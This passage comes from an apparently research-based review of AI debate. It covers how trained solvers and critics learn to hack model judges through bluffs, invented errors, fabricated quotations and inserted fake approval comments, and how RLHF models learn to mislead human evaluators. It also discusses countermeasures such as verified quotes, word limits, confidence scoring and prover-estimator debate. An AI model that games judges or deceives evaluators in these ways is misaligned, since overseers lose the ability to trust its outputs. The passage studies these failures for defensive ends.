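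| Heavy | 43.6% | 56.4% |

The two figures in each row add up to 100%, as they would if the table recorded which side won each debate. The toxic debater argued for the motion in some debates and against it in others, so the table doesn't show how often that debater won or whether heavier toxicity helped or hurt.

A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose the toxic debater argues for the motion in half of the debates. Let *p* be its chance of winning when it argues for the motion and *q* its chance when it argues against. Then

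win rate of the side for the motion = ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*).

If toxicity works equally well on both sides, *p* equals *q* and the result is always 50%, whether toxic debaters win half of their debates or three quarters of them.

Under heavy toxicity, the side for the motion won less often than in polite debates, and the side against won correspondingly more often. The claim that heavy toxicity lowers win rates is therefore true only of the side for the motion. It is consistent with the finding that toxic debaters usually won, and it doesn't show that they would have done better by being milder. Testing that would require the toxic debaters' own win rate at each level of toxicity.

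### Hostile instructions change agreement more than answers

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured what debaters say about each other's arguments separately from their own answers. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Before each turn, the speaker received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to stress-test each position and avoid agreeing without a good reason, or no instruction about tone. The speaker then replied, rated its agreement with the argument it was replying to, and restated its own choice.

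Depending on the group, speakers reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The difference also appeared in the text of the replies. When Gemini 3.8 Flash read the replies without seeing the ratings or instructions, it gave the same rating as the speaker in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases.

Yet members' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, so the models could sound far more or less agreeable without changing their answers.

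This need not conflict with the toxic debaters' success, because the experiments measured different things. Qian measured how the instruction changed the speaker that received it, whereas Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold measured whether the speaker's target gave in. The hostility in Qian's study was also much milder, closer to that of a demanding reviewer than a bully. Qian's discussions lasted a fixed number of turns, so no speaker had to give in for them to end.

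The stable choices also don't prove that the models were good at resisting pressure. Even without any instruction about tone, speakers strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the arguments they answered, so many had little reason to switch. Qian didn't break down the final choices by tone, so we can't tell from the results whether hostile turns led more speakers to switch than friendly ones did.

A model can also lose some confidence in its reasons without changing its answer. After another model pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its earlier position fell from completely agreeing to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, rarely changed its rating. The comparison replaced the other model's argument with neutral filler text to check that the drop didn't come just from reading more words.

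Like Qian's discussions, an AI debate with an outside judge can end without either side giving in. Hostility could still affect the verdict by changing the opponent's replies. A polite debater under attack might concede minor points, spend its limited words calming the exchange or stop pressing its best objection. The judge would then read a weaker case, even if the insults didn't sway the judge directly and the polite debater never changed its answer.

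## Whether debaters trained to win learn to rely on style

A style that wins a few extra debates hardly matters to any one judge, but training can turn it into a habit. Suppose a debater writes emphatically 1% of the time, and wins 52% of its debates when it does and 50% when it writes plainly. If each round of training makes a style more common in proportion to how often it wins, the odds of emphatic writing grow by a factor of 0.52 ÷ 0.50, or 1.04, every round:

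odds after *t* rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.04ᵗ.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the debater writes emphatically half the time after about 117 rounds and 99% of the time after about 234. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but emphatic writing can still become the debater's usual style through a 2-point advantage that few judges would notice.

A trick that works on the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill at the task. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. When they rewarded it for verified answers, it scored much better on those problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller when a judge supplied the reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

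*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study, concludes that when the judge is not fully reliable, even small errors in judging may disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what debaters learn.

### Training with and without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed what can happen without an opponent. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to check each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to check each program. Training made people approve of the models' work more often but barely made the work more accurate. These are the shares of wrong outputs that people accepted:

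| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A developer who watched only for an aggressive tone would have missed the changes that Wen and colleagues describe. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but what they invented afterward was more convincing, such as plausible statistics. The trained models also contradicted themselves less often and wrote programs that were harder to read. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

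In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained one small model to debate copies of itself and another to act as a consultant. Both argued about stories that the judge couldn't see. At each turn the researchers sampled two speeches, played the debate out from each and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts.

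| Change over training | Debater | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | Up 4 points | No clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% |
| Correlation between win rates under the training judge and under GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The drop in the consultant's quotations was barely significant, but by the end, 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The bottom row suggests that the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one judge, while the debater had learned to argue in ways that other judges also found convincing.

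This is good evidence that having an opponent can push training toward content, but rebuttals may not be the reason. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read side by side the cases of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. It was also just as accurate with one-round debates, which had no replies, as with two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that bare assertion is less effective when the judge can compare it with a well-supported case.

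In one sample debate, the two trained copies open their replies almost identically, each accusing the other of "a misinterpretation" of a character's words. An accusation that both sides make gives the judge no reason to prefer either.

### Training a solver against a critic

In Arnesen's experiment, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues instead let the solver choose its answer to problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The judge's votes determined the solver's reward, *r*, and the critic received 1 − *r*. The judge wasn't trained, so it couldn't learn to recognize the debaters' tricks.

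For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with verified answers in place of a judge. The judge model could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

To detect judge hacking, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

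MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.5 and the MCC is 0.6. If the solver then learns to make every answer sound convincing, so that the judge accepts 90 of the right answers and 70 of the wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.8 but the MCC falls to 0.25. A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

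Similarly, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The 2-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate how certain it is, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The longer-lasting accuracy matters more in practice, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

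Some of that durability could come from slower learning. The researchers quartered the learning rate to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver without a critic might also have taken longer to hack the judge with the same changes.

### How the solver and critic came to write

Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also inserted comments that imitated the judge or an opponent approving its work. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

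In one published example, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the solver had to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 was already done. It answered 128, then added an imaginary opponent's verdict ("Bob can't find flaws") and declared its own confidence ("Confident. I'm right. Easy derivation."). Although the researchers had told the judge to ignore persuasive language, it repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted it. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point during the afternoon's work.

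With a critic present, the solver's answers late in training no longer showed these habits, except for the shortcuts and an occasional claim that a problem was flawed. The critic, by contrast, often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, and it quibbled about the wording of problems. One version of its instructions told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest case against them. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both versions, because the reward influenced it more than the instructions did.

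The critic's tone grew more forceful too. Kenton and colleagues describe in a blog post how it used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In the early runs where the critic won through sheer length, the solver's accuracy also collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. Critics with 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable, so a harsher critic doesn't necessarily make the solver less accurate.

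In two sample debates, the critic announced that it had found the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. It had found a real mistake in an optimization problem in one debate but was bluffing about a correct solution in the other, so the confident phrase was little help in telling whether an error was real. The judge worked through the algebra and reached the right verdict each time.

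The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic relied mostly on bluffs against this judge, which was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis.

When the researchers let the solver rebut the critic, it also used capital letters and accusatory language against the critic. In one case, the critic had only asked the judge to look closely at a derivative. The solver, whose answer was right, replied that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and that the critique was "baseless".

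The accusations are the closest these runs come to incivility, and they appeared in the setup that worked best with the weakened judge. Accuracy and the judge's MCC held up best with a rebuttal, next best with a critic alone, and worst with neither. But the rebuttals also explained the mathematics, so the improvement doesn't show that the accusations helped.

### When critics learn to object to everything

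Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that used Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both solver and critic. Its solver also became more accurate, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were correct. In a version with two turns each, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often.

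| | Google DeepMind experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| Problems | Contest mathematics with room to improve | Easier contest mathematics that the solver had largely mastered |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |
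| Judge's reliability | Held steady for much longer than without a critic | Fell |

The looser length limit is an obvious possible explanation, since the DeepMind critic also came to dominate when it could write at length. It can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a length limit but kept rising in the Qwen experiment. The Qwen solver may have had less to learn from the judge because it had largely mastered its problems before training began.

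The judge's strength also seems to matter. In the Qwen experiment, the stronger judge was slower than the weaker one to drift toward rejecting correct solutions. But the two experiments used different models, problems, instructions and training methods, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. The Qwen results described here come from only one random seed per method.

A solver can keep improving under a judge that a critic has hacked, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the critic's harsh language reduces those figures to 30% and 10%, the gap is still 20 points. Harsh language damages the solver's training most when it lowers the acceptance rate for right answers more than for wrong ones, for instance by making it harder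 for the judge to tell real objections from invented ones.

The DeepMind team saw a similar split between the two roles when it told the debaters to mislead the judge. Solvers that started out giving wrong answers on purpose soon stopped following the instruction, because they could win more easily with correct answers, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Critics facing the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training because they could still win that way.

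### How much the opponent's training adds

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with a method that takes less compute: it sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems with no critic, this selection made the solver win more often even though fewer of its solutions were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

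The DeepMind team, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment's method picks the best response to one problem at a time, so it can't show a habit developing across many problems. The group warns that reinforcement learning might favor "universal judge-hacking" behaviors that its method would miss. Its main experiments also covered only 28 problems.

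Its critics had no private space to reason, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge was suspicious of them. This fits the view that speakers lose credibility when they are caught overclaiming. Training would therefore favor critics that check before they accuse, but only if false accusations are exposed. A trained critic could instead learn never to withdraw one.

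Showing the judge two answers at once isn't enough to prevent hacking. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions with no critic, the solver hacked the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This seems to conflict with Arnesen's finding that reading two cases side by side accounts for most of debate's benefit. But Arnesen's consultants had trained one at a time and had not been trained to win the comparison. A format that helps a judge assess existing arguments may stop helping once debaters train against it.

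### Which styles training favors

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared debating styles by writing 35 sets of instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these instructions argued about stories hidden from the judge. After each round, the researchers kept the better half of each family and had a model write new variations on it, for 20 generations.

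In the run they describe in detail, rational strategies led for most of the contest, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Appeals to authority and emotion never took the lead. A shorter experiment might have suggested that competition rewards reason. But this was one run with a small model, and it changed the debaters' instructions rather than the models themselves. In another run, strategies that won more often also led to more accurate verdicts, so competition wasn't simply selecting for deception.

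The mathematics experiments don't show whether a confident or rude tone wins debates, because nobody rewrote a trained critic's objections in a calm tone and showed both versions to the judge. The forceful tone might have helped the critic win, or it might have spread along with the bluffs and the extra length. Training rewards a response as a whole, so capital letters that happen to appear beside a successful objection can become more common even if the judge ignores them.

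Elasky and colleagues point to a different weakness in judges. In their debates between untrained models, most failures came from accepting the solver's way of breaking down the problem or from treating an unchecked claim as checked. These errors leave judges more open to rhetorical dominance than to rudeness, since a calm critic could exploit them just as well.

The problem may also be worse outside mathematics. A judge can check a disputed step in a proof, as the Gemini judge did when it rejected the bluff about a geometric sequence. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions. The judge was also a language model, and human judges might find a page of accusations in capital letters ridiculous. Training against human judges would then favor a different approach, perhaps the smooth, consistent falsehoods that fooled Wen's evaluators.

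The critic's manner matters less if nobody uses the critic after training. The DeepMind team plans to keep only the solver's first answer, so it will let the critic lie as long as the solver learns to be correct. A developer who wants to show debates to users, or use the trained critic to review other work, would also have to worry about the critic's bluffing.

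## Debate rules and judging procedures that reduce the effect of style

On its own, a rule against rudeness would probably change how debaters dominate an exchange without stopping them. A developer who read the transcripts from Google DeepMind's training runs might start with such a rule, banning capital letters and accusations. It would be easy to write, and software could help enforce it.

In the invented ferry dispute, deleting the insult from the uncivil version leaves the plain version, but the dominant version has no insult to delete. "Only the harbor log matters here" is courteous, yet it excludes every other record and forces the opponent to argue about what counts as evidence. A debater could also thank its opponent for mentioning the radio records before declaring them irrelevant. If sneering no longer helped debaters win but sentences like these still did, training would favor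 them. Every transcript in the detective debates had to pass a quality check that covered respectful conduct, yet the manipulations that Liu and colleagues tested still affected verdicts.

Other designs target different parts of the problem:

| Design | Target | Evidence from debates |
|---|---|---|
| Verified quotations | False claims about a source | Direct test |
| Word limits | Winning by volume | Direct test |
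| Simultaneous turns and swapped order | Advantages of speaking first or last | In use, partly tested |
| Cross-examination | Evasion and shifting meanings | Informal trials |
| Credit for a critic that agrees | Objections to correct answers | In use, effect not isolated |
| Neutral rewriting | Tone, insults and formatting | None; tests outside debate |
| Scoring stated confidence | Bluffing | None; proposal only |
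| Prover-estimator debate | Arguments too tangled to refute | None; mathematical proof only |
| Scoring judges' probabilities | Exaggerated or careless verdicts | In use, effect not isolated |
| Checklists and separate ratings | Verdicts based on a general impression | None; tests outside debate |
| Warnings about rhetoric | Persuasive wording | In use, discouraging |
| Directing judges to evidence | Inattention to checkable facts | None; proposal only |
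| Panels of judges | Errors that differ between judges | Direct test |

Even the direct tests mostly measured accuracy or win rates. They didn't compare how well a confident or rude debater did with and without the rule, so they are only indirect evidence about tone.

### Quotations and length

Verified quotations give the judge something to rely on besides a debater's manner. In Khan and colleagues' debates, debaters marked the passages they quoted, and software labeled each one "verified" if it exactly matched the story and "unverified" otherwise. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotes.

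They then compared three kinds of debate, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters and judge. Debaters could only quote in the first, only argue in the second, and do both in the third. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone. Letting debaters add their own prose to the quotes made the wrong side more persuasive and lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily.

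This is good evidence that restricting what debaters can say in their own words improves verdicts, at least with a model judge. But removing the prose removes misleading interpretations and made-up context as well as tone, so the comparison can't show how much of the harm came from tone. Khan's team kept the prose in its main experiments because it was more natural for human readers.

An accurate quote can still mislead if the next sentence in the story changes its meaning. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two debaters could together reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round, so the judge depended on the opposing debater to supply missing context. Khan's model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite their instructions. A developer could avoid that problem by deleting unverified quotes before the judge reads the debate.

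The larger limitation is that many disputes have no text to quote. Khan and colleagues expect other fields to need different kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also point out that some of a model's knowledge may be hard to cite.

Word limits are meant to reduce the advantage of longer arguments. Khan's team noticed that when a debater revised its arguments in response to criticism, they got longer and won more often, but the team couldn't tell whether the arguments had also improved. So it ran a tournament on 291 questions with six debaters instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words. Debaters that wrote more earned higher ratings from GPT-4 Turbo. In later debates, the team asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

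Kenton and colleagues also needed word limits to keep their critic from dominating. The drawback is that some correct arguments are long. Word limits also don't stop a debater from imposing a framing in a few words that an opponent needs many words to undo, so a very tight limit could help a dominant debater.

### Turn order, questions and concessions

When debaters write simultaneously, neither gets an extra chance to rebut the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns because earlier debates had favored the second speaker. Michael and colleagues hid each round's speeches until both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which debater that was.

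When debaters speak simultaneously, neither can answer the other's final turn, so either can bluff there without being challenged by the opponent. Liu and colleagues let debaters reinterpret earlier evidence in their rebuttals but didn't let them introduce anything new. This rule could reduce the problem, although they didn't test it separately.

Showing the judge each debate in both orders corrects for a consistent preference for whichever side appears first or second. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a stricter version on models that compared pairs of chatbot answers, counting a verdict only if the judge reached it in both orders and otherwise recording a tie. This doubles the number of judgments, and in debate training a tie would give neither side a training signal.

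*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a cross-examination rule from OpenAI's 2019 debate project. The rule lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, to discourage evasion and shifting definitions. AI systems are easy to copy, so the main drawbacks are extra computation and a longer transcript. The team did not measure in its informal debates how much the rule improves accuracy.

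Letting the judge ask questions seems less useful. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds. Model judges did worse when another model asked questions on the judge's behalf. The human result surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear.

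Another rule lets a critic concede without losing. In the DeepMind runs, a critic that admitted a solution was correct conceded defeat. Elasky and colleagues told their debaters that both could win if the solution was correct and the critic agreed, but that the critic would lose if it disputed a solution the judge accepted. They also ruled out some ways of changing the subject. In programming problems, the critic couldn't complain that a program was slow or used too much memory, and the solver could adopt any reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem.

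These rules target dominance more directly than a politeness rule does, because they limit what a debater can make the argument about. But the judge's verdict still decides whether the critic wins, so a false objection helps the critic whenever the judge believes it. Elasky's debaters were untrained, and a critic trained under the same rules might learn not to accept the invitation to agree, much as DeepMind's critic did not follow its instructions to be an honest broker.

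### Rewriting both sides in neutral language

A more direct approach is to have another model rewrite both debaters' statements in the same plain style before the judge sees them. If it works, neither side can gain from sounding more confident, rude or polished than the other.

The best evidence on reducing the effect of style comes from outside debate. Model judges tend to favor their own answers over other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether this preference depends on style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% with the attractive style, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 8.4% to 5.9% with the humorous one. Some preference remained in both cases, perhaps because the judges also liked the content of their own answers.

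Rewriting can also erase information the judge needs. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) used rewriting to hide whether a person or an AI system had written a sentence in a peer review. One set of instructions had a model preserve the criticism but remove first-person wording, emphatic adjectives and hedges. A second set allowed only declarative facts, so a suggestion to add a type of experiment became a statement that the reviewed paper lacked one.

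Removing hedges could be disastrous in a debate, though it makes sense when the aim is to disguise the writer. Under these rules, "the ferry probably left first" and "the ferry left first, beyond any doubt" would both become "the ferry left first". The careful debater would then be claiming more than the evidence supports, and the bluffer's exaggeration would no longer be there to attack. If the opponent had already objected to "beyond any doubt", the judge would be reading a complaint about words that had been removed.

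A safer rewriter would start by removing features that carry little information, such as bold type, capital letters and insults. Formatting alone is worth removing because it can sway model judges. Soumik had five model judges compare answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points or similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators.

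The rewriter must also keep the debaters' mistakes. When *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had a model rewrite conversations to sound more expert or more polite, it told the model to change only the tone and keep every number and error. A debate rewriter would need the same instruction, because correcting a false claim would protect the debater who made it. Developers would also have to check whether the rewriter followed the instruction equally well for both sides.

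Even a perfect rewriter would leave some rhetorical dominance in place, because some domineering statements are also claims about the evidence. For example, a faithful rewrite has to keep the claim "Only the harbor log matters here."

### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of deleting expressions of certainty, debate rules could make debaters put a number on them and penalize numbers that turn out to be wrong. One suitable penalty is the Brier score:

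Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Suppose two debaters each make claims that are true 70% of the time. One bluffs by stating 99% confidence in every claim, while the other is calibrated and states 70%.

| Debater | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.294 |
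| Calibrated debater | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.210 |

The bluffer usually gets the smaller penalty, but its average penalty is higher because its rare penalties are so large. If bluffing raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the developer can cancel that advantage by subtracting about 0.6 times the Brier score from the reward, since the bluffer's average penalty is 0.084 higher and 0.6 × 0.084 is roughly 0.05.

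This rule only works if someone knows which claims are true. If the developer uses the judge's opinion instead, and the judge accepts 90% of the bluffer's claims but 70% of the calibrated debater's, the bluffer's average penalty drops to 0.098 while the calibrated debater's stays at 0.210. Both the verdict and the confidence score then reward bluffing.

A developer could score only the claims that software or a trusted source can check. If only a tenth of the claims can be checked, the penalty on each one has to be about ten times as heavy to have the same average effect, which makes training noisier. Debaters might also learn to bluff only where nobody can check, or to pad their arguments with safe claims such as "harbors keep logs". Scoring only disputed claims would help reduce the padding.

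No experiment described here trained debaters this way. Michael and colleagues did give their human debaters graded scores, but they based those scores on the probability the judge assigned to the debater's answer, so a debater who bluffed successfully would have scored well.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol that relies on stated probabilities throughout. Its main purpose is to stop dishonest debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, but it also leaves debaters very little room for rhetoric.

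The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, says how likely claims are to be true. In simplified form, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
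4. A fixed rule works out what those probabilities imply about the larger claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process on that claim.
6. Once the claim is simple enough, the human judge decides whether it is true.

Later rounds carry larger rewards. In the last one,

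Alice's reward = *d* × (judge's answer − Bob's probability),

where *d* is 1 if she said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. The judge's answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Bob gave a claim a 30% chance, Alice said that was too low and the judge finds the claim true, she gains 0.7 and Bob loses 0.7. If the judge finds it false, she loses 0.3.

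Suppose Alice splits a false answer into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to find the false one. Here he can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw gives her no advantage.

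Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward close to or below a known level without vastly more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can reach that level, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims don't overturn the larger one. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies are worthless. A proof that needs every step to be correct is much more fragile. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects her case.

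The mathematical version leaves Alice no room to insult Bob or declare the matter closed, because nobody makes a speech. Bob communicates only in probabilities. Alice can list claims, choose one and say which way Bob is wrong. She also has to supply the material for the judge's final decision without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to what Bob said.

Alice still words the claims and chooses which one reaches the judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a version in which the judge also checks in every round whether Bob's estimates are consistent, which gives wording more chances to affect the result. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. Bob could try to predict the judge's biased answers, but Alice could then choose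 claims for which those answers contradict one another, so Bob would have to contradict either the judge or his own estimates. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue.

The small guaranteed reward for honesty makes this worse. The proof shows that an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(*d* + 1), where ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors and *d* is now the number of times the debaters break a claim down. In the drug example, where ρ is 4, three breakdowns reduce her guaranteed reward to 1/256, or about 0.4% of the most she could gain in the final round. A dishonest Alice might earn more than that if she could use wording to shift the judge's final answers by even 1 percentage point.

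The protocol also assumes that Alice and Bob know the same things and have similar abilities, which is plausible if they are copies of one model. Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, praised the mathematics but doubted that the protocol would handle her original examples of obfuscated arguments. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers corrected the definition in July 2026.

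They don't expect developers to copy the protocol exactly. For experiments, they suggest giving the two debaters different jobs, training the estimator more often than the prover, and having both models state the probability that each step of an argument is true. A judge could compare the two sets of probabilities without reading either debater's prose.

### Rewarding judges for honest probabilities

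Rules for debaters work better if judges have a reason to resist a good performance. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the probability, *p*, that the judge finally gave to the correct answer:

judge's score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Scores are never positive, and the best possible score is zero.

Under this formula, judges score best on average by reporting their true confidence. A judge who is 70% sure of an answer and reports 70% scores an average of −0.88 before the length penalty. Reporting 95% instead lowers the average to −1.35, because the judge scores −4.32 if that answer is wrong. Judges earned the same hourly pay whatever they scored, but they competed for places on a leaderboard.

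The formula lowers judges' scores when they are fooled, but it doesn't stop style from swaying them, since a judge can honestly report a belief that a confident tone created. The judges also learned the right answer after every debate, so they could notice which habits were misleading them. This resembles the free feedback that weakened the influence of confident advisers in the weight-guessing experiments. Michael's judges were fairly well calibrated, although they were overconfident when they felt surest. There was no comparison group of unscored judges, so we can't tell how much the scoring contributed.

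The length penalty encourages judges to end debates sooner. In 33% of their mistakes, judges had stopped too early, either after a single round or just after changing their minds, before anyone could answer their latest reasoning. The score also requires an answer key, so developers could use it to train and select judges on questions with known answers, but not to reward them on the questions debate is meant for, whose answers are unknown.

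Even without further scoring, developers can use judges' honest probabilities to discard doubtful verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts that human judges were at least 75% sure of, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. The same filter would have failed in the detective debates, where judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

### Checklists, warnings and checkable evidence

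Liu and colleagues propose that judges rate three things before giving a verdict: how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and how well each side answered the other. The idea comes partly from court research and partly from competitive debate scoring sheets. Separate ratings might keep a strong impression of one debater from determining the whole verdict. The third rating would also penalize a polite debater who ignored every awkward question, which a rule against rudeness would not.

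Soumik tested judging procedures with five models on 400 pairs of chatbot answers rather than on debates. The most successful method combined a five-part scoring sheet, step-by-step reasoning and a second reading with the answers in reverse order. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved less, and their gains could be due to chance. The scoring sheet alone produced no statistically significant gain.

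People respond to style too, so a judge that agrees with them may still be swayed by it. Soumik's judges also gave their verdicts separately from their ratings, so a judge could score one answer higher and still choose the other. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, only deriving the verdict from the scores nearly removed the effect of assertive wording. A debate checklist should probably do the same and have no item for fluency or clarity, which a debater could win on tone. However, a fixed formula may give the wrong verdict when one fact outweighs everything else.

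Warnings are easier to implement but have worked less well. Telling the DeepMind judge to ignore persuasive language didn't stop a solver from hacking the judge, and warnings about speech style didn't help mock jurors. Liu and colleagues also cite research that found generic warnings and labels on AI-generated content insufficient.

A warning may work better when it tells the judge what to do about a specific trick. The DeepMind judge was also told to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, and was warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist. That gives the judge a test to apply, whereas "ignore persuasive language" leaves the judge to work out which language is persuading it. But the test also rejects some correct solutions that cite real theorems. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this instruction separately.

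Judges could also be told what to look for. In the detective study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people may have mentioned physical evidence mainly in mysteries where it pointed clearly to the culprit. Liu and colleagues present the finding as a reason to test such instructions, not as evidence that they work.

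### Training judges and adjusting their verdicts

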